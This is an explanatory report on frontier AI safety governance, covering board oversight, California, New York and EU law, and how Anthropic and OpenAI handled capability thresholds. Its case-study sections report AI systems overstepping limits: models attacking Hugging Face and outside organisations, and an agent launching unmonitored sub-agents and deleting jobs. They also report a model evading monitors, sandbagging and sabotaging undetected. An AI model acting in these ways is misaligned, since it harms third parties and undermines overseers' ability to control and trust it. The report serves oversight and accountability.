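The governance bodies that accept Google's risk assessments are internal councils rather than committees of the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council.

Alphabet's directors are further from the decision to release a model than the directors of a company that makes only AI, because they also oversee advertising, cloud computing and many other businesses. To them, a model's release may look like one product decision among hundreds. They can still instruct management to hold a model back, but only if they know about the planned release.

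An Alphabet director could ask which council accepted the last safety case, who chairs it, and whether its members also have product launch targets. The board could also agree which cases must come to it, such as any model at a Critical level or any release that a council member opposed.

### What it takes to say no

A director needs to hear the case against a release as well as management's case for it. At Anthropic, the internal comments on a Risk Report are a good place to start. The director can ask what the most serious objection was, what the company did about it, and whether the person who raised it is now satisfied. If the comments contain no serious objection to a difficult decision, the director should find out whether anyone felt able to make one.

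The same papers are much more useful to a board before approval than after. Refusing in advance delays the company, but objecting after the release forces it to take a working product away from customers, and some of the harm may already have happened by then. Anthropic's board could ask to receive each draft when the chief executive does, with a few days to object. This would add little delay, since the report would already be complete.

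The director then needs enough votes to stop a release. At Anthropic, four directors can do so when all seven seats are filled, and a director who is outvoted can take the objection to the trust. A director at OpenAI would most naturally go to the Safety and Security Committee, because it has explicit power to halt releases.

Directors also need some independence from the people they are refusing. The LTBT's trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, which makes it easier for them to accept a costly delay. But a director who relies on management to explain every test result can't judge management's case independently, however few shares they own. Narasimhan and Liddell have backgrounds in medicine, finance and government, so advisers who don't report to the chief executive would be especially useful to their committee.

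A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still be forced to reverse its decision if employees and investors don't accept its reasons. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review found that the cause was a breakdown in trust rather than a concern about safety, so the episode did not test whether a board can stop a dangerous model.

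A board can prepare for a possible refusal by agreeing in advance which findings would lead it to refuse a release, and by telling staff what those findings are. It can also ask management to rehearse a refusal on an ordinary working day. The rehearsal would cover who stops the launch, how quickly, and what the company tells its customers.

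## Which parts of a policy can the law enforce?

Whether the law can enforce a commitment depends largely on which document contains it. A Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary, but California requires the largest developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it, and New York will do the same from January 2027. To meet duties of this kind, Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework. If a company breaks a promise in a framework the law requires, the state can seek a penalty for the breach itself. If the promise appears only in a voluntary policy, a claimant usually has to show that the company misled someone or that its directors neglected their duties.

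### Why a company keeps two documents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, begins with findings that voluntary policies were already an industry practice among major developers, but that some developers reported too little to protect the public. Lawmakers therefore made publication compulsory and let each company decide what to write in its policy.

OpenAI keeps its Preparedness Framework partly for practices that go beyond the law. It also applies regardless of how much computing power went into a model, whereas the legal duties start at a fixed amount. Some of the work done under company policies also helps meet legal duties. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic's Risk Reports contain broadly the same information that companies must send to California and the European Union.

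Companies can also limit their legal risk by keeping the documents separate. A company can be penalized for breaking a promise in the legal framework, so a careful lawyer will keep that document general and put ambitious promises elsewhere. For example, OpenAI's promise to halt development at its Critical level appears only in the Preparedness Framework.

Keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal framework may not protect a company completely. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, wherever they appear. Suppose a developer writes in its voluntary policy that it filters dangerous biology requests, then switches the filters off and leaves the statement up. It could break the law even if its legal framework never mentions filters. But a company does not make a false statement by announcing that it is dropping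 a promise.

California could also argue that the voluntary policy is part of the legal framework. SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", which fits most voluntary policies. OpenAI has made this argument easier by writing that its voluntary policy and its legal framework "together describe" its practices. Its legal framework also refers readers to the voluntary policy for details of how OpenAI approves releases.

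### What the three sets of rules require

New York's law is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53. The European Union's AI Act instead imposes general duties. Companies can meet these duties by following a detailed Code of Practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code |
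|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; the safety duties cover models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations |
| What the company must publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | The same, with more detail in the framework | A summary of its training data; companies that sign the Code also publish a summary of their safety framework where necessary |
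| Must it follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Signatories commit to do so; the Act itself requires them to assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
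| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

SB 53 requires a framework to cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use. It does not set the thresholds or the required strength of the safeguards. A company could therefore comply by fully following a weak framework, or break the law by falling slightly short of a strict one.

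A company can also change its framework, and it has 30 days to publish a material change with its reasons, so for up to a month outsiders may be reading a version the company no longer follows. But changing a commitment afterwards does not excuse having broken it. If a company has both missed a commitment and reworded it, the board should check which happened first.

New York requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. Before operating a frontier model in New York, a large developer must also file a statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and it must help pay for that office. The statement covers ownership and contacts, not safety. The office's rules could matter more, since the department has broad powers to write and enforce them, according to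 Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer that just meets the $500 million revenue test would pay at most 0.2% of its revenue for one violation in California. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, the European maximum would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. California could claim for several violations, but SB 53 has no rule for counting them, so one missed safeguard on a model with a million users might be one violation or many.

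In Europe, signing the Code is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it meets the Act. Signatories send their full safety framework to the Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is only the public summary of the framework it sends, so an outsider can't tell from the summary alone whether OpenAI has kept every promise it made to the regulator.

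Unlike either American state, the Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order the company to withdraw it, which could cost the company more than the fine.

### Could federal law override the states?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state acts. If it does, SB 53 will not apply where that law pre-empts it.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", as reported in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so companies still have to comply with those laws unless a court or Congress intervenes.

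Two drafts in Congress would go further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal in the House by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Pre-emption could therefore leave developers with stricter rules than they have now, since neither California nor New York can block a model for being dangerous.

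Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive November's midterm elections, though she thinks a federal standard could follow. A board would be unwise to delay preparing for New York's January deadline in the hope that federal law will pre-empt the state's.

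### The coding model dispute

An early dispute over SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke the law by releasing the model without safeguards required by its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, and the framework requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of such a model.

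OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model with High cyber ability could also work independently for long periods, and it did not think this model could. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

SB 53 excuses a misleading statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act has no similar exception for a company that fails to follow its framework, so honestly misreading it would not automatically be a defence. California would still have to persuade a court that its own reading of the framework was correct, which is harder if the framework is vague.

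OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published three months later, does not specifically require protection against misalignment when a model reaches the equivalent cyber level. If the same dispute arose today, OpenAI could argue that the promise was voluntary. California would then have to treat the two documents as one framework or show that OpenAI had misled the public.

### What regulators have done since the summer

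The first major enforcement efforts came after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

California opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) announced a demand for evidence at the end of September. The state sued OpenAI on 15 November, alleging that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). These allegations could fall under SB 53's ban on misleading statements or California's older consumer laws, so the case may have consequences well beyond the $1 million penalties.

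The incident also exposes a gap in SB 53's reporting rules. If a model breaks into another company's systems, injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage, the developer may not have to report it. The main exception is when the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This exception doesn't apply if the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, lawmakers amended the bill to limit some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

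In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, including whether the attacks had affected any organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the inquiry as the first test of the new rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

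The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, October 2026) reports that lawyers dispute this. The Commission's case would probably be stronger for a model that was already on sale in Europe. If the exemption covers both incidents, European law may have little power over a model while its developer knows least about it.

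### When a missed promise misleads investors

Securities law can apply to promises that no AI statute covers. Suppose a developer states in its voluntary policy that it vets every customer it exempts from its biology filters. Its staff then exempt 40 customers without vetting them in order to meet a sales target. No one is hurt, but a newspaper finds out and the share price falls.

If the company repeated the promise in the prospectus for a share offering, investors could sue under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. They would have to show that the registration statement, which contains the prospectus, misstated a material fact or was misleading because it left one out. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. Directors have a defence if they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to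 believe the statement.

Liability under section 11 depends on whether the registration statement was true when it took effect. If staff had already exempted the 40 customers, the sentence "we vet every customer" was false. If staff exempted them six months later, the sentence had been true, and investors would need a different legal claim.

Investors would usually sue under Rule 10b-5, which covers false statements in connection with any purchase or sale of shares, including shares in private companies. They have to show that the company knowingly or recklessly made a material misstatement, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. Investors might have a good case if the chief executive received a report about the exemptions and then told them that vetting was working. The case would be much weaker if the report never left the sales department.

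Many sentences in safety policies are too vague to support either claim. In 2017, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Hewlett-Packard over its chief executive's breach of the company's ethics code, because the code set out aspirations rather than facts about how people behaved. A court would probably treat "We are committed to safety" the same way. Missing a Roadmap goal is also unlikely to count as fraud, unless the company knew it would miss the goal when it told investors about it.

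Warnings can create liability too. In 2021, the same court allowed a case against Alphabet to proceed because the company had allegedly described a security risk as hypothetical after discovering a real problem. An AI company that warns that its models "could" escape a test environment should therefore say so if one already has. Anthropic's finding about automated research now appears in a securities filing, so the company's lawyers have to check later statements about the threshold against it.

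These claims protect investors' money rather than the public. If a company broke an important safety promise and gained customers by doing so, its shareholders would have no loss to recover until the truth came out.

### Customers and the public

California's Unfair Competition Law lets the state and some private claimants challenge business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A practice is unlawful if it breaks another law, and fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts have used several tests of unfairness, and a common one weighs the harm to consumers against the reasons for the practice.

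A company that skips vetting it promised could be acting unlawfully if the promise was in its SB 53 framework, and fraudulently if it advertised the vetting to customers. Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's penalties. But the act preserves existing legal remedies, so a private claimant might use a breach of SB 53 to seek a court order under the Unfair Competition Law. The RAISE Act creates no private right to sue.

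A private claimant must also have lost money or property because of the practice. Someone who paid for the model because of its advertised safeguards may qualify, but fear of a biological attack is probably not enough. Organisations can sometimes qualify if they had to spend money responding to the practice.

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division under California law on 12 November 2026, according to Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026). The Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* (2026) reported that the nonprofits want the court to halt further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on the law against unfair business practices and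 quotes company leaders' warnings about the technology.

The nonprofits don't need to find a broken promise if they can show that development itself is unlawful or unfair. But they will have to convince a judge that they have suffered the kind of loss that lets them sue, and that a court should make a decision usually left to lawmakers. Safety policies could help either side, because they contain the companies' descriptions of catastrophic harm and evidence of what the companies do to prevent it.

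Business customers that depend on a safeguard should write it into their contracts. This is more reliable than suing under the Unfair Competition Law, because California courts are reluctant to let large companies use that law in disputes over their own contracts. The contract could legally bind the developer to maintain the safeguard, give notice before changing it, and let the customer leave without penalty if the safeguard changes.

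### A director's duty of oversight

Anthropic, Alphabet and OpenAI's commercial company are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs their directors' duties. The duty of oversight comes from the *Caremark* case of 1996, which the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in 2006. Directors can be personally liable if they made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting and controlling risks, or if they had one but consciously ignored its reports. Either way, the claimant must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job, and most of these claims fail.

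*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's most important risks. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Managers had received warnings, and the company was subject to food safety inspections, but the board had no committee or regular process for discussing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. It held that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a board-level system for monitoring such a central risk, and that management's routine compliance work did not meet this requirement. Boeing's directors later agreed to settle a similar claim over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million.

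Preventing catastrophic misuse is arguably as central to an AI developer's business as food safety is to an ice cream company's. In the vetting example, the directors would risk liability if they had no regular way of learning whether safeguards were working, or if they learned about the unvetted customers from a report and did nothing. They would probably not be liable if they had a sensible reporting system and the sales staff fed it false information.

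SB 53 makes oversight claims against directors easier to bring. Delaware courts have been much more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring illegal conduct than for ignoring business risks. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over its losses on subprime mortgages. Breaking a voluntary promise might once have looked like a business risk, but breaching the company's SB 53 framework is illegal. Directors also can't knowingly let the company break the law, even if the $1 million penalty would cost less than compliance.

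The act also makes it harder for directors to claim they didn't know about a problem. A large developer must let staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report dangers or violations anonymously. It must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except that an officer or director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Once directors receive a report about a skipped safeguard, they need to be able to show what they did about it.

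Officers also have a duty of oversight, as the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's. At Anthropic, this duty could apply to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would then have to report serious warnings to the board.

Shareholders usually bring oversight claims on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to people the model has harmed. Before suing, they often ask to inspect the board's records. Delaware narrowed their inspection right in 2025, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board papers. If a board discussed a missed commitment thoroughly but its minutes record only that management gave a safety update, the directors may struggle to prove they did their job.

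## What did companies do when their models reached a threshold?

Anthropic and OpenAI have strengthened their safeguards before they were sure a model had reached a threshold, and then released the model. Anthropic has also declared one threshold met because of what it expects from future models. Both companies recognised dangerous abilities fairly quickly, but Anthropic took eleven months to notice that one of its most important filters was off for tens of thousands of people.

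### Anthropic moves to ASL-3

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, using that standard for the first time. Its earlier models had all run under ASL-2, for which Anthropic trained them to refuse dangerous requests and protected their weights against opportunistic theft. ASL-3 required protections that could withstand sophisticated attackers without state backing.

Anthropic began preparing ASL-3 protections before it had a model that needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require them, but models in the near future might. Anthropic planned to filter conversations as they happened, review them afterwards, and respond quickly when someone found a new way around the filters.

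When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not yet determined whether the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so it presented applying them as a precaution. But its policy at the time left it little choice, because this uncertainty was enough to require them.

Anthropic therefore did what its policy required, and because it had prepared early, it could release the model and the safeguards together. The current policy doesn't include that rule, so Anthropic could decide a similar case either way today.

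### Eleven months without a filter

From that release until April 2026, the filters did not run on conversations in which Anthropic's contractors talked to its models and rated the answers. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms for this work, and they had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which cites the August 2026 Risk Report.

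The cause was a flag that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It disabled two layers of protection that should have backed each other up. It turned off both the filters and the logging, so the conversations never reached the systems that look for misuse afterwards.

In February 2026, Anthropic described manual vetting for any customer exempt from its filters. Outside vendors had vetted these contractors instead, and many of the vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers that Anthropic plans for. Anthropic conceded that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

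After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to check every message people had sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful could have served harmful as well as harmless purposes. This is reassuring as long as Sonnet 5 flagged any dangerous conversations.

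On a strict reading, Anthropic unknowingly fell short of its own standard from the first day of ASL-3. It disclosed the problem in its next Risk Report, on 14 August, about four months after fixing it. It also corrected its February report, which "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic now says the risk from known chemical and biological weapons was low in February, rather than "very low" as it first reported.

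Anthropic had a second failure on the same platforms. In April 2026, an outsider told the company that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, the contractors could use Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. It found no theft of model weights or customer data.

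### What else the August report disclosed

Anthropic wrote that the filter gap made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz discussed several issues that Anthropic had already found.

Anthropic monitors the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers for signs of trouble. If training rewards or penalises that reasoning, the model can learn to write what looks good. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of the grading, but found that it had leaked in during 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and in smaller shares for several other models. The company had previously believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, but then found more.

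In another case, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not monitor gave an agent an open-ended task. The agent started other agents with no monitoring and no permission checks, on computers with very sensitive resources. Anthropic found out because the agent deleted other jobs, apparently by accident. For several generations of models, Anthropic had also misconfigured a filter that should have kept transcripts of deceptive AI behaviour out of its training data.

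Mowshowitz's opinion of Anthropic still improved moderately, because he had expected mistakes at least this bad and was surprised that the company disclosed them.

The company also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, from "very low" to "low". It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". Before publication, the company gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked the model to check the draft for omissions and misleading statements.

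Claude's review took 24 minutes. It described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised the complete redaction of an important incident. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair and published them, but did not have time to address them fully.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the same section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but made no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they had much less evidence than Anthropic's own model did.

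Anthropic had also narrowed its threshold for novel weapons since February. The threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers, but it now covers only those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In August, Anthropic concluded that its models might give the relevant attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to declare that they had crossed it. There may be good reasons for the change, but Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because that is the point of committing in advance.

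### OpenAI's Astra reaches Critical

Earlier in the summer of 2026, OpenAI took a week to notice that its other models had attacked Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). In response, it stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, then restored these abilities one project at a time. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some of Astra's.

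On 6 August, OpenAI concluded from Astra's own results that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability, and it announced this the next day. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and tightened the protection of the model's weights. It also promised to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

On 18 August, OpenAI still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, along with many smaller projects. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. On 1 September it announced that Astra was Critical, and on 3 September it released the model.

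The evidence for the Critical rating included much more than the perfect score on a public test. OpenAI worried that material from that test might have been in Astra's training data, so the company built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. On the new test, Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, Astra also broke through a well-protected browser and could run commands on the computer once a single file was opened. In a well-protected operating system, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

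OpenAI's framework required it to halt development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI paused Astra's large training run earlier, when it only suspected that the model was Critical, but continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. It restarted the large run four days before announcing the rating.

By the time of that announcement, OpenAI had concluded that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. So the public never saw a period when OpenAI had declared a model Critical but was still working out how to make it safe. The framework allows this, because OpenAI sets the Critical standard itself. But outsiders had only two days between the announcement and the release to question whether that standard was high enough.

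The two-week training pause is also weaker evidence of the framework's effect than the restrictions of 7 August, which OpenAI tied directly to the threshold. OpenAI introduced the pause because of the security incident, and the framework alone might not have led to it.

### The safeguards on Astra

OpenAI needed to guard against malicious users and against Astra attacking systems on its own. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The filters and account monitoring had to catch the rest. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI limited the most advanced cybersecurity features to a small group of testers.

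OpenAI tested whether Astra would attack without being asked by giving it extremely difficult or impossible hacking tasks and leaving nearby systems open to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its normal safeguards off, went after those systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

That was a large improvement, but OpenAI disclosed on release day that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break security rules. Still, the company was relying on monitoring as a second layer of protection, and the new model was better at avoiding it.

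OpenAI also gave Astra new uses soon after its release. On 29 September, it added a section to the model's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra (OpenAI, 2026). A board that approved the model in early September would have needed to ask about it again by the end of the month.

### Anthropic approaches its research threshold

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if a model could replace its research staff, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and AI is plausibly the cause. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that its evidence on this threshold did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk was very low.

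Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR criticised the small sample and the framing of the questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence that had appeared since.

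By the August report, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products. An unreleased model, which the report calls Model 2, scored 62.8% on an internal test of diagnosing problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos 5 had scored 50.3%. Anthropic thought a score of about 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff, so it concluded that this part of the threshold was still some way off.

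The pace of progress was much closer to the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic publicly estimated that AI had less than doubled that pace. It rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before. It described the threshold as a possible early warning of dangerously fast progress, equivalent to having between a thousand and ten billion times as much computing power within a year, compared with 81 times in the policy's example of a doubling.

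The private version of the report was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under a factor of two, and that the company thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version would have known which side of the threshold Anthropic had chosen, but not how close its estimate was to the threshold.

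### METR's November findings

METR examined Anthropic's records and interviewed its researchers from 12 August to 29 October, but did not try the unreleased models. It published two assessments on 5 November, one of which covered the August report and models as they stood on 15 July. METR calculated from the private report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

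The other assessment covered October. Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times would not have surprised them.

Part of the evidence came from an index that combines many test scores. The index had started rising about 1.9 times as fast as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed relatively slowly before late 2025, which could make the later speed-up look larger.

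Even a doubling on this measure might not meet the policy's definition, because some of it had other causes. METR estimated, very roughly, that AI accounted for 80% of the increase. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the rise, and the pace without AI would have been 1.2. Anthropic's policy compares the actual pace with the pace expected without AI's help, which gives 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7, below the threshold. If the pace had tripled, the ratio would be 3 ÷ 1.4, or about 2.1, above the threshold. METR's range therefore includes results on both sides of the threshold.

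*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz added that anyone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could mistake the acceleration for a single jump, but that the unreleased models made a lasting change in pace more plausible.

Readers could not settle the question themselves because they could not see the redacted evidence. METR said they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". It also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the details could help other laboratories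 go faster.

### Three versions of the prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and it changed its account of the threshold twice in two weeks. Zinner compared the three filings.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not recognise a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
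| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress |

The 2 November change matters because investors get a different picture when a company admits that something has happened than when it warns that it might. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the new safety text alongside quarterly revenue of $17.0 billion, so investors received both in the same document.

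In the final version, Anthropic also removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. The determination therefore rested on a forecast, but Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when. METR had seen forecasts for future models but could not share them because of Anthropic's redactions.

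Because of the share sale, the news became public about three months before Anthropic's next Risk Report was due. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages two days after the filing.

In its August report, Anthropic had said it planned to finish its preparations by the time its models reached this threshold. Some of that work was still unfinished in the autumn. Declaring the threshold met early is a good use of a forecast if Anthropic finishes the work before a model actually reaches the threshold.

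By early December, Anthropic had not changed its policy in response. Its pause of 30 November was about hacking, not automated research. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the evidence from METR's tests of public models was becoming harder to interpret.

### Who noticed, and what it cost

Companies found dangerous abilities faster than they found broken safeguards. OpenAI routinely tests new models for hacking ability, so it needed only a few days of testing to suspect that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. No comparable test showed Anthropic that its biological filters were off. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic also did not discover that its models had broken into real systems until it reviewed old tests after OpenAI's disclosure.

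The research threshold falls between these cases. Anthropic's staff knew in the summer that they were close to it, but almost four months passed between the August report's coverage date and the announcement that they had met it. A slow decision is understandable when the evidence is so uncertain, but it is also risky because the threshold is meant to warn of a process that could speed up quickly.

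OpenAI's response to Astra had the clearest downsides. The company said the new security work caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and the monitoring used computing power that could have gone to other work. OpenAI also warned customers that its safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. ChatGPT users could review a paused action and continue, but in software connected directly to the model, the task would stop.

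The research threshold has required much less of Anthropic so far. Anthropic's determination did not oblige it to delay a model or apply a particular safeguard that day.

The filter gap would probably have been easy to prevent. A company can regularly test every route to its models, including those for staff and contractors, by sending a harmless request that its filters should block. If the model answers, the filter is off on that route. A board could ask for the results of this check along with those of the capability tests.

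## How far can a board rely on a policy as a sign of good governance?

A strong frontier safety policy is evidence of good governance, but weaker than it looks. A director who infers good governance from a strong policy assumes that the policy will last, that someone independent checks it, that it covers the risks the director worries about, and that companies with better policies behave better. Anthropic's best-known promise lasted about two years and five months. Outside checks have improved, but they depend on the companies' consent. Most everyday risks fall outside the policies, and the published grades for policies don't show that companies with higher grades behave better.

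### How the promise to pause weakened

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through successive versions of the policy. Anthropic widened the exception and then dropped the promise.

| Version | Promise | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause training or delay release until the safety procedures are in place | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent |
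| 2.0, October 2024 | Train or deploy no model capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
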